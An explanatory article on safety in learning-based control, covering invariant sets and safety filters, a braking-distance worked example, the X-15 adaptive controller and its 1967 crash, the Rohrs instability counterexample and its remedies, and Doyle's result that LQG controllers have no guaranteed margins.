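# Model-Based Safety Constraints and Data-Driven Adaptation in Learning-Based Control

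## Models, data and safety constraints in a control loop

Control engineering makes physical systems, such as aircraft, cars and robot arms, behave in a desired way. In learning-based control, a branch of the field, the controller is shaped by measurements from the system as well as equations written down beforehand. The branch has had its own sessions at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a yearly meeting of control researchers, since 2016. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) count 182 papers in those sessions.

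With a good mathematical model of a machine, an engineer can prove that a controller will keep the machine within a safety limit, as long as its real behavior stays close enough to the model. Engineers can often use data alone to control a machine that nobody knows how to model, but they then have no such proof. Since the 1950s, researchers have been trying to build controllers that combine provable safety with this flexibility.

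### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop. At each tick of a clock it receives the state of the system, which is the list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next (for a car on a straight road, position and speed). It then picks an action, such as a braking force. The system moves to a new state and the loop starts again. When the controller has access to the whole state, the loop takes this form in the notation of Schoellig and colleagues:

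xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),  uₖ = π(xₖ),  with the requirement g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0

Here k counts the ticks, x is the state and u is the action. The function f is the dynamics, the law that takes the system from one state to the next. The controller π is the rule that turns states into actions, which machine learning researchers call a policy. The function g encodes the safety constraint. For a car approaching a wall, g could be minus the distance to the wall, which stays at or below zero as long as the car has not crossed the wall's surface.

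The remaining term, w, is the disturbance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, use it to represent everything the model fails to predict, including gusts of wind, worn motors and errors in the equations. They also point out that if the disturbance is allowed to be large enough, some model will fit any recorded history of any machine. In the extreme case, the next state equals the disturbance, which can take any value. Such a model is never wrong, but it is useless because no action has a predictable effect. A designer who wants to prove anything therefore has to state how large the disturbance can get. This disturbance bound must be large enough to cover the disturbances that actually occur and small enough to leave the machine some actions it can take.

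### Why meeting the constraint now is not enough

Checking the constraint at every time step is not enough to keep a machine safe, because machines have momentum and their motors have limits. As Hsu and colleagues observe, a drone that has not hit anything is still in trouble if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be on a course that no steering can correct.

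In another example, a motor balances a pendulum upright, and about half of the angles the constraint permits are unsafe for a pendulum starting at rest. The rod is 1 m long, the mass is 2 kg, the motor can supply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, and the constraint allows a lean of up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. If gravity is 10 m/s², it pulls a pendulum leaning at angle θ over with a torque of 20 sin θ newton-metres. At 0.3 radians that is 5.9 newton-metres, nearly twice the motor's maximum. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians therefore satisfies the constraint but will soon break it whatever the motor does.

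The standard way to guarantee safety without looking infinitely far ahead is to use an invariant set. A set S of states is control-invariant if, from every state in S, some available action keeps the next state in S. If S also lies within the constraints, a system that starts in S can satisfy them forever, because such an action exists at every step. The robust version requires the next state to be in S for every disturbance within the stated bound, not only when the disturbance is zero.

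Safety in this sense differs from stability, the older concern of control theory. A stable system can be unsafe if it crosses a limit while settling towards an equilibrium. A system can also be safe without ever settling, as long as it stays inside the safe set.

Finding some invariant set is usually easy. A robot standing still in a static room, clear of all obstacles, is in one, but a robot that only stands still is not useful. Hsu and colleagues report a milder form of this problem in early self-driving prototypes, which took the off-ramp when they could not merge safely onto a moderately busy motorway. Designers therefore want the largest invariant set within the constraints, which Hsu and colleagues call the maximal safe set. It contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. Using a smaller set rules out some safe behaviour, which is one source of what the field calls conservatism.

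An invariant set also lets separate components handle the task and safety. One controller pursues the task. A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes, lets it through if the next state would stay in the set, and otherwise changes it, ideally as little as possible. The filter relies on a fallback policy that can keep the system inside the set if it has to take over. Hsu and colleagues show that, with a filter built on the maximal safe set, the best task controller performs as well as the best controller that handles task and safety together. The filter's designer need not know the task, and the task controller can be a partly trained neural network or a human with a joystick.

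Nobody can compute that perfect filter for most robots of practical interest, so practical filters approximate it, and the families of filters differ in the mathematics they use to do so. Wabersich and colleagues compare the three main families and note that all of them rely on a mathematical model of the system. Anyone who uses a filter therefore has to trust the model instead of the policy.

### Robust but rigid, adaptive but without bounds

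Model-based and data-driven control are usually compared as a trade-off between robustness and adaptability. In a figure caption, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) describes model-based approaches as robust but "rigid and not flexible to unseen scenarios", and data-driven approaches as able to adapt to the unforeseen but "not bounded against unwanted cases". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same comparison. It describes control theory as starting from a given dynamics model and giving guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to pursue a numerical reward, adapts readily to new contexts but gives up formal guarantees.

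Both statements come from surveys and are ways of organising the literature, not measured results. They are broadly right, but only if the four words are defined narrowly.

A property is "robust" if it holds for every disturbance within a bound that the designer fixed beforehand. In the classical form of robust control that Brunke and colleagues describe, the controller does not change after it is designed. A disturbance larger than the bound voids the proof, so "robust" here does not have its everyday meaning of being able to cope with surprises.

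The word "rigid" covers two complaints about model-based control. First, the form of the model is fixed, so there is no guarantee for situations that its equations cannot express. Second, a controller designed for the worst case stays cautious even when conditions are milder, which Brunke and colleagues say usually yields poor performance. Some model-based methods are less rigid. Adaptive control, which Guerrier and colleagues count among the model-based methods, adjusts the controller's parameters while the machine runs, although the form of the equations containing those parameters stays fixed.

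"Adaptive" is the least precise of the four terms. It can mean that a policy keeps changing in operation as new data arrive. More often it means that the policy was trained on so many conditions that it copes with a wide range of them after it is frozen. A frozen policy handles conditions its designer did not foresee, as long as training included something similar. Schoellig and colleagues write that the performance of learning-oriented methods on real machines depends strongly on the coverage and quality of the training data. Describing these methods as adapting to "unforeseen cases" therefore overstates what they can do.

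"Without bounds" means that nobody has derived a set of states that the system will not leave, though its motors still have limits. In a table comparing families of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". A policy learned this way may run for years without a failure, but nothing in the learning process rules one out.

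The same table shows that a method can learn from data and still have a guarantee. Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, learn the dynamics from measurements. According to the table, they satisfy constraints with a stated probability, under assumptions about the prior and the noise. Brunke and colleagues write in their review that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. The two camps differ in whether anyone has stated, and can defend, a bound on how wrong the model is.

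The term "model-based" has different meanings in control and reinforcement learning. In control, a model-based method derives its constraint from a stated dynamics model and a stated bound on that model's error. In reinforcement learning, a model-based algorithm predicts future states and rewards with a model, usually one it has learned itself, and uses the predictions to choose actions. A model-free algorithm learns directly from experience which actions lead to high reward, and generally needs far more experience to do so. Guerrier and colleagues describe the typical fault of model-based algorithms as model bias, where the controller performs well in the learned model but poorly on the real machine. Model-based reinforcement learning with no bound on its model's error therefore counts as data-driven, despite its name. When such algorithms have safety guarantees, these come from added parts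 such as a safety filter.

### Three strengths of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers promises of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues sort them into levels. At the top, the system never violates the constraint: g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 at every tick, for every disturbance that the design allows for. One step down, it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability p:

Pr( g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ p

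The lowest level only encourages safety. A designer can make violations expensive in the objective that the controller minimises, or can set a budget for them. With c(x, u) measuring the violation at one tick and d as the budget, the requirement reads

E[ Σₖ c(xₖ, uₖ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs. The budget form is the one that reinforcement learning mostly uses in training.

These levels differ more than their formulas suggest. In Brunke and colleagues' formulation, the probability applies to each time step separately. Suppose a controller runs at ten steps a second and satisfies its constraint at each step with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps. The chance that it runs for 100 seconds without a violation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Hsu and colleagues instead define their probabilistic guarantee as the chance that the system never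 fails, which is a much stronger guarantee at the same probability.

Let c count the ticks beyond the limit, and let the budget d be an average of one tick per run. A policy that exceeds the limit for one tick in every run meets this budget, and so does a policy that stays within the limit for 99 runs and exceeds it for 100 ticks in the hundredth. The difference matters if the limit is the edge of a cliff, but hardly matters if it is a temperature above which a motor wears out sooner.

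Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable when stakes are low, such as for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can be allowed to bump into things if it does so rarely enough. They are wary of such guarantees for cars because most dangerous events are rare, so a car could fail every time in some unusual condition and still look safe in the statistics.

Even the strongest level is conditional. Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee only states conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, in answer to the objection that formal methods chase an impossible "absolute safety". Makers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which they built the car. A disturbance bound similarly limits the conditions under which a proof holds.

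### A car, an obstacle and an uncertain brake

A small calculation shows how all this plays out. A car travels at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, towards a stationary obstacle. Its braking capability a, the deceleration it reaches with the brakes fully on, lies somewhere between 4 and 8 m/s². Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the documentation of a software library for driving-safety checks, contains the same two figures as a rule of thumb from German driving schools, along with the caution that modern cars can reach 12. A car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. That is 50 m at the bottom of the range and 25 m at the top. (Reaction time comes on top. One second of it, Intel's starting value for an automated car, would add 20 m to every distance.)

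A robust design assumes the worst-case deceleration, 4 m/s², and brakes while 50 m remain. Let s be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed, and define the margin m = s − v²/8, the distance left over after a stop at 4 m/s². Under full braking with deceleration a, the margin changes at the rate v(a/4 − 1), so it cannot shrink if a is at least 4. The states with m ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set under full braking, and a car that starts braking in this set cannot reach the obstacle while still moving. A safety filter for this car would let the driver, human or neural network, do anything until the next action would make m negative, and would then brake.

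If the true value is 8, the car stops 25 m short, leaving half the distance unused. This matters a great deal in traffic. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the braking assumptions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with provable following distances that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye were running in test cars. (Weast worked at Intel, and Intel paid for the research, which makes its criticisms more credible.) For a car travelling at 25 m/s on ice behind one on a good surface, they calculated a safe gap of more than half a kilometre. Few people would want to own a car that kept such a gap on a dry road, even though it would be safe.

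The design fails if the bound is false. If *a* is 3 m/s², as it might be on a slippery road, the margin shrinks throughout braking and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

A data-driven design might learn from past stops that a is about 7 and so brake at 28.6 m instead of 50 m. If a is actually 5, the car needs 40 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 10.7 m/s, about 38 km/h. With 7 in place of 4, the margin's rate of change is v(a/7 − 1), which is negative when a is 5. The car therefore leaves the set the design treats as safe, even while braking as intended.

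A better average would not help much. Suppose a varied evenly between 4 and 8 from one stop to the next. The best single guess would be 6, and a car that relied on it would hit the obstacle in half of its emergency stops. Braking too early wastes only a few metres of road, whereas braking too late causes a collision. Few learned policies rely on a single number, though. One that had crashed often enough in a simulator with varying brakes would start braking earlier. But its safety margin would depend on the mix of conditions in the simulator, and nobody would have written that margin down.

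The hybrid uses data to narrow the range of possible values of a, rather than to replace the range with a single estimate. If measurements show that a lies between 6 and 8, the car can brake at 33.3 m, and the two-line proof still holds with 6 in place of 4. This recovers two thirds of the distance between the worst case and the best. The table shows the result of each rule for four possible true values of a.

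| Rule | Brakes at | True a = 8 | True a = 6.5 | True a = 5 | True a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, a ≥ 4 | 50 m | stops 25 m short | stops 19.2 m short | stops 10 m short | hits at 10 m/s |
| Point estimate, a = 7 | 28.6 m | stops 3.6 m short | hits at 5.3 m/s | hits at 10.7 m/s | hits at 15.1 m/s |
| Narrowed range, a ≥ 6 | 33.3 m | stops 8.3 m short | stops 2.6 m short | hits at 8.2 m/s | hits at 14.1 m/s |

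When the true value is 8, the narrowed range gives up nearly 5 m more road than the point estimate, but it avoids the collision at 6.5. At a true value of 5 it still ends in a crash, though a slower one. The guarantee now depends on a being at least 6, which has to be established from data because it cannot be proved from the model of the car. If the data give a 99 per cent confidence interval, the guarantee drops from the first strength to the second, and it holds only while conditions resemble those of the measurements. Koopman and colleagues list what can change: brakes overheat or get wet, tyres wear, and in snow the car in front may be braking on a cleared track while the one behind has its wheels slightly to the side, on ice. They write that designers who enter a limit that is only probably true into the proof as a worst case are doing something that "simply buries the problem".

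One proposal is to divide the operating domain into many narrow ones, such as flat dry pavement or a steep icy road, and to prove that a given following distance is safe in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain for the road it is on. The proposal's proponents concede that this can look like just moving the uncertainty around, but it at least tells engineers what to test.

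So a hybrid has to show that its narrowed bound contains the true value, with a stated probability if certainty isn't possible. It also has to detect early when the bound stops being true. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle, still at 20 m/s, relying on the range from 6 to 8. It is well inside its safe set. Then a sensor reports possible ice, and the software goes back to the cautious range from 4 to 8. Under that range the car needs 50 m to stop, so it is now outside the safe set, although it broke no rule on the way there. To be inside, it would have to be going no faster than 17.9 m/s. Returning to a cautious bound works only from states that were already safe under it. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the car to switch before conditions change, for instance by slowing down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather.

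Gentle braking reveals little about the hardest stop a car can make, so useful measurements have to come from braking close to the limit that the car is meant to keep in reserve. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because an algorithm that explores has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. For cars, Koopman and colleagues suggest exercising the brakes now and then to check that they still perform, but leave open how often a car should do this and what instruments it would need.

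## The first adaptive controllers, 1959 to 1985, and the limits put on them since

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and the pilot glided back to land after the rocket burned out. It reached altitudes as high as 354,200 feet (108 km), where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. Lower down, the air could press on the aircraft with up to 90,000 newtons per square metre, so a tail movement that had no effect at the top of a flight could jerk the aircraft violently a minute later.

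A controller with a fixed gain, the number by which it multiplies an error to get its correction, is poorly suited to an aircraft whose airspeed and altitude vary widely. Engineers could measure both and look up a suitable gain in a table, but that required good aerodynamic data for conditions in which hardly anyone had flown. The Air Force wanted a controller that would find the gain by itself. It tried the idea on two jet fighters and in June 1959 ordered a version for the X-15. That version, Honeywell's MH-96, first flew on the third aircraft, the X-15-3, in December 1961, and pilots used it on 65 flights.

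### A gain kept at the edge of instability

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A reference model, a description of how the aircraft should respond, turned the command into a smooth target rate. The MH-96 compared this target with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by its gain and moved the tail accordingly. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the target more closely, but if the gain is too high, the corrections are so strong and late that they overshoot and the loop starts to oscillate.

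The MH-96 looked for that point and stayed there. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to hold the oscillation below a preset size. The oscillation had a known frequency, above that of the aircraft's own swaying and below that at which its structure vibrates, so a filter could pick it out. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky write the signal that drove the gain as

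y = |G(s) δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable oscillation. The gain rises when y is negative and falls when y is positive. The rule uses no information about speed, altitude or aerodynamics.

Pilots liked the X-15-3's adaptive controller, especially outside the atmosphere and during reentry. Its high gain damped oscillations in thin air, before aerodynamic loads built up, whereas fixed-gain aircraft often kept oscillating into the dangerous part of the descent. One pilot called the X-15-3 "vastly superior" in those two phases and said he had time left to check instruments and sightsee. Pilots rated the aircraft almost equally in the other phases. The fixed-gain aircraft responded differently at different speeds, but throughout those phases their oscillations died out quickly enough that pilots did not mind.

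Features unrelated to adaptation deserve some of the praise for the MH-96. It could hold an attitude automatically, and it blended the tail surfaces with the small rockets that steered the aircraft in near-vacuum, so the pilot could work both with one stick.

NASA's engineers also found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Electrical noise, turbulence and frequent pilot inputs all produced signals in the monitored band, which lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. It was worse when the gain rose too high. A large command could saturate the electronics, which then stopped passing on the oscillation that the gain changer monitored, so the gain rose past its critical value and the loop became unstable. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than 26 degrees a second, so saturation in one axis left none of that rate for the other.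 This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights before the accident.

### 15 November 1967

On the 65th of these flights, Major Michael Adams lost control of the X-15-3 and was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

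Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on. Adams continued the planned experiments while the nose drifted slowly to the right. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. He came out of the spin 29 seconds later, in an inverted dive, and within another 7 seconds the MH-96 was driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their stops as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

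Dydek and colleagues asked whether the controller could have caused this by itself. They simulated the aircraft in six degrees of freedom with a reconstructed MH-96, and checked that it flew a normal mission with an altitude error generally below 1 per cent of the maximum altitude. They then cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80 per cent, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated heading drifted, stayed near 15 degrees for a while and drifted again. The aircraft left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillated.

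A modern adaptive controller then took the place of the MH-96. It is added to a conventional controller designed at ten points along the planned trajectory, and it accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. Under the same 80 per cent loss, it completed the mission almost as well as with no fault, although the surfaces were at or near their limits for long stretches.

The 80 per cent figure is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings of the accident and worked from the radio transcript. They modelled an electrical disturbance as a single lasting mechanical loss, although on Barshi and colleagues' timeline the disturbance had ended 8 seconds before Adams reported the spin. Unlike in the real flight, the simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. The simulation therefore shows that the assumed failure would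 have been enough to cause something like the crash. One simulated fault cannot support the same paper's much broader claim that a controller of this kind would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights without incident. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious, referring to what "might have led" to the crash.

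NASA's later reviews attribute the accident to several causes. According to NASA (2015), designers had flown the probe at lower altitudes without trouble and assumed it would work higher up, not knowing that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments together because they affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. One instrument had two modes, and the pilot seems to have mistaken one for the other. Ground controllers had seen erratic data for minutes but still told him he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could very likely have been saved if the controllers had called it off.

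These reviews do criticize the MH-96, though. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to structural loads from the system's oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control. Engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate but had considered this harmless, as it mostly had been on earlier flights.

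### How a small disturbance drives the gain up

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s several groups had adaptive controllers that did, and in 1983 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how little those proofs covered. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied controllers that compare the machine's output with a reference model, as the MH-96 did, but set their gains by a different rule. In its simplest form the rule is

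dk/dt = γ · w · e

where k is one of the controller's gains, w is the signal that this gain multiplies, e is the amount by which the measured output falls short of the reference model's, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If a gain was multiplying a large signal while the output was wrong, the gain probably contributed to the error, so the rule changes it. When the error is zero the gain stays where it is.

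The proofs assumed that no outside disturbance reached the output and that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between action and output that nothing in the machine compensates for. Real machines always have further fast lags, from motors, sensors and bending metal, that designers leave out of the model.

The test machine in the paper responds to its input u as

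y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

in the notation that control engineers use for differential equations, with s standing for the rate of change. The first factor is a simple lag with a time constant of one second, and the adaptive controller assumes that this is the whole machine. The second factor is the unmodelled part. It looks harmless, since its own motions are well damped and die out in a fraction of a second. The reference model is another simple lag, three times as fast as the first factor. The controller has two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output, and γ is 1.

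The plainest case has a command of zero and a constant disturbance of d = 3 on the measured output, such as a sensor with an offset. Write K for the strength of the feedback, so that the controller applies u = −Kz, where z is the measured output. The reference model's output is zero, so z is both the signal and, apart from its sign, the error. The rule becomes

dK/dt = z²

A square is never negative, so K can only grow. Once the loop settles, z equals 3/(1 + 2K). A larger K makes z smaller, which slows K's growth, but z never reaches zero, so K never stops growing.

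A rising K would do no harm if the machine were the simple lag, because the loop would be stable for any positive K. With the unmodelled factor included, a standard stability test on the equation above shows that the loop is stable only for K below about 17. In the simulation, K starts at 0.65 and rises slowly. The output looks settled for a long time, with a small steady error, until K passes that limit and the loop becomes unstable.

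A vibration has the same effect. If the measured output contains a sine wave, the error contains it too, and the product of two sine waves that are in step is positive on average. If the waves have amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, the gain rises by an average of ½ac cos φ per second while the vibration lasts. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output. Halving that disturbance therefore makes the time to instability four times as long, but does not prevent instability.

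The adaptive loop can also become unstable more quickly. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the test machine's output under its starting gains lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency adds to the error. The loop then amplifies the error, and does so more strongly as its gain grows.

| Command | Disturbance on the output | Result in simulation |
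|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stays stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | settles for a long time with an error, then unstable |

A further run had a less damped unmodelled part and a smaller vibration, 0.1 sin 8t. The gain drifted more slowly but did not have to drift as far before the loop failed, which happened after about the same time.

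Even if a designer keeps bad frequencies out of the commands, some disturbances will still get into the machine. The 1983 paper gave the example of the 60-hertz hum from the American electricity supply. It concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

### The replies

In the journal version, which has the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited that conclusion to the algorithms "as they are presented in the literature" and left open how the adaptive systems then in use differed from them. The journal printed a commentary by Karl Åström after the paper. Åström had a stake in the dispute because the criticized algorithms included the self-tuning regulator he had devised with Björn Wittenmark.

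Much of the discussion concerned excitation, the variation in the command. When the command varies enough, only one set of gains can make the machine follow the reference model, so a gain that drifts produces an error that corrects it. In the constant-disturbance example, nothing corrects the drift, because the command is zero and the reference model never moves. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps, but only at low frequencies, since rapid excitation destabilised their machine. They also cautioned that the amount of modelling error it makes tolerable "may be extremely small".

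Twenty years later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still considered practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted. He treats the Rohrs case as one of several unexpected failures that each need an explanation as well as a fix. The MIT rule, an early method that adjusts a gain in whichever direction reduces the squared error, could fail unpredictably. Some controllers ran smoothly for long periods and then suddenly began to oscillate. His point that a model fitted to a machine is valid only for a restricted range of controllers applies well beyond the algorithms of the 1980s. An adaptive system that uses such a model to change its controller can leave that range.

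### Limits on the adaptation

The remedies engineers settled on all limit how far or how readily the gains can change. The constant-disturbance example is simple enough to test them on.

With a dead zone, adaptation stops whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, K stops growing at 2.5, far below the limit of 17, and the controller leaves an error of 0.5 uncorrected. With a threshold of 0.05, K would have to reach 29.5 before adaptation stopped, and the loop would become unstable long before that.

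Leakage adds a term that pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = γ · w · e − σk

With σ = 0.01, growth and leakage balance at K ≈ 5.8. But the leak also operates when no error remains, so a gain that has reached the right value slowly drifts away from it.

Projection confines the gains to a set fixed in advance, for instance K ≤ 10. The controller that rescued the simulated X-15 has a soft version of this. Its adaptive law, in Dydek and colleagues' notation, is

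dθ/dt = −Γ ω eᵤᵀPB sign(Λ) − θ (1 − ‖θ‖/θₘₐₓ)² f(θ)

The first term is again the error times the signal, with matrices that weight the aircraft's different motions. The error eᵤ excludes the part caused by a control surface reaching its stop, so the controller does not adapt in response to a limit it cannot change. The factor f is zero while the adjustable parameters θ are smaller than θₘₐₓ and one otherwise, so the second term acts only when the parameters are outside the permitted set, pulling them back. The paper calls the design "provably correct", but its stability analysis linearises the aircraft's motion around the planned trajectory, so the description applies to flight near that trajectory.

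To use any of these remedies, the designer must supply a number that adaptive control had seemed to make unnecessary. A dead zone requires a bound on the disturbance, and projection requires a rough estimate of the gain at which the neglected dynamics become dangerous. Researchers in robust control, which developed during the same years, concluded more radically that the controller should be designed for the worst case and then left unchanged.

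L1 adaptive control, a later method, allows fast adaptation but puts a low-pass filter between the adaptation and the machine. The estimator can update as quickly as the computer permits, but only the slow part of its correction reaches the actuators, so it does not excite the fast dynamics. The filter also prevents the controller from cancelling disturbances faster than the filter. Rohrs and colleagues had already rejected filters as a cure in 1983, but those filters were applied to the machine's output or the error signal, and they left the instability in place or moved it to a lower frequency.

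Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, tested the Rohrs case in flight. They used a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot, and the adaptive controller adjusted the turn rate commanded to the autopilot. Onboard software added the unmodelled dynamics. One version interfered within the frequencies at which the aircraft normally manoeuvres, and another imitated a flexible airframe. In a third test, the left aileron was locked. They first flew a conventional adaptive controller to confirm that the set-up reproduced the instability of 1983. The L1 controller then kept the aircraft stable and its behaviour predictable.

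Lena Valavani, who helped construct the original counterexample, co-wrote the paper, as did Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao, who developed L1 control. Dobrokhodov and colleagues say that the older remedies compromise the adaptation and do not always prevent drift. Yet some of those remedies were included in the same flights, and they also restored stability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that L1 control remains stable in the Rohrs case, but weaker evidence that L1 control is needed for stability there. The case for L1 has to rest on the other claim made for it, that a designer can calculate in advance how the aircraft will behave while the controller is still adapting. Dobrokhodov and colleagues say that the earlier modifications did not make this possible.

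### A rocket and a drone

NASA returned to adaptive gains for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries its Orion crew capsule. The design, called adaptive augmenting control, monitors for oscillation as the MH-96 did, but adds adaptation to an ordinary fixed-gain controller that engineers tune first. The adaptive part raises that controller's gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when undesirable frequencies appear in the signal. It does little on a flight that goes as predicted, whereas the MH-96 pushed its gain to the edge of instability on every flight. NASA describes the algorithm as simple and predictable, with direct ties to classical stability margins, the standard measures of how far a loop is from oscillating.

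In 2013 NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 fighter, whose own controls made the aircraft rotate like the much larger rocket. The fighter flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including extreme scenarios. Alongside those flights, NASA commissioned the review of the X-15 accident to see which of its lessons applied. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, pointed out that a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century explained the X-15's oscillation, and that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed it.

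The rocket first flew in November 2022, without a crew. A normal ascent is a weak test of the adaptive part, which is meant for abnormal ones. The F/A-18 flights are more informative about those.

Neural-Fly, a drone controller that researchers at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, applies limited adaptation to a learned model. Before the drone is put to use, they train a neural network on flights in several different winds. The network's outputs, φ(x), are a small set of patterns from which the air forces in any of those winds can be put together:

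force ≈ φ(x) · a

The network is frozen in flight, and the controller updates only the coefficients a. It does so using the tracking error and the difference between predicted and measured force, with a leakage term to keep the coefficients from drifting. Like the early adaptive controllers, it adjusts a few numbers in equations of fixed form, but here the form is learned from data. A few coefficients can settle within moments of a gust, much faster than a whole network could be retrained.

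The stability proof for Neural-Fly bounds how far the drone strays from its path. The bound grows with the part of the force that the learned patterns cannot express, which can be large in a wind unlike any in the training flights. The proof does not establish safety, because it limits only the drone's distance from the path. Adaptive barrier functions combine the same kind of parameter update with a limit on where the machine may go.

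## Design for the worst case, 1978 to 2005

Robust control relies on a fixed controller and a stated disturbance bound. John Doyle showed why the bound has to be stated in 1978, when he built an optimal controller from a good model and found that a tiny error in the model could make the controlled system unstable.

### An optimal controller with no margin

By the 1970s engineers had a standard method for turning a model into a controller, known as linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The model consisted of linear equations for the machine and the strength of the random noise acting on it and on its sensors. A Kalman filter used the model to estimate the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplied the estimate by gains chosen to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. If the model is exact, no other controller achieves a lower average for this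 sum.

The regulator tolerates large errors when it receives the true state. An actuator can push half as hard as the model predicts, or many times harder, without making the loop unstable. It was an open question whether any such tolerance survives when the regulator has to work from the filter's estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that no tolerance is guaranteed in that case.

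His counterexample has only two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,  measurement = x₁ + noise

Suppose the real actuator pushes m times as hard as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0,  with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and σ is the strength of the noise assumed to act on the machine in the filter's design. If both are 60, d and f are both 10, and the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 1 per cent stronger than in the model. Larger values of q and σ shrink this margin towards zero. Designers had been raising both in the belief that this made their controllers less sensitive to error.

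The model in this example represents uncertainty only as noise, which is independent of the controller's actions. An actuator that is too strong produces an error proportional to the controller's own action, and that error feeds back through the loop. The design method cannot account for the possibility that the actuator is 10 per cent off, so the optimal controller can be very close to instability. Doyle, who did the work for Honeywell, the maker of the X-15's adaptive controller, concluded that designers had to test the stability margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the model used to design the filter, which can restore much of the lost margin.

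### Planning inside a tube

A stability margin doesn't keep a machine within limits. Model predictive control, which was developed in refineries and chemical plants, handles limits directly. At each time step, a computer plans a sequence of actions that satisfies every constraint over the next few seconds or minutes, applies the first action, and then plans again. The plan depends on the model's accuracy, so an unmodeled disturbance can push the machine over a limit that the plan only just satisfied.

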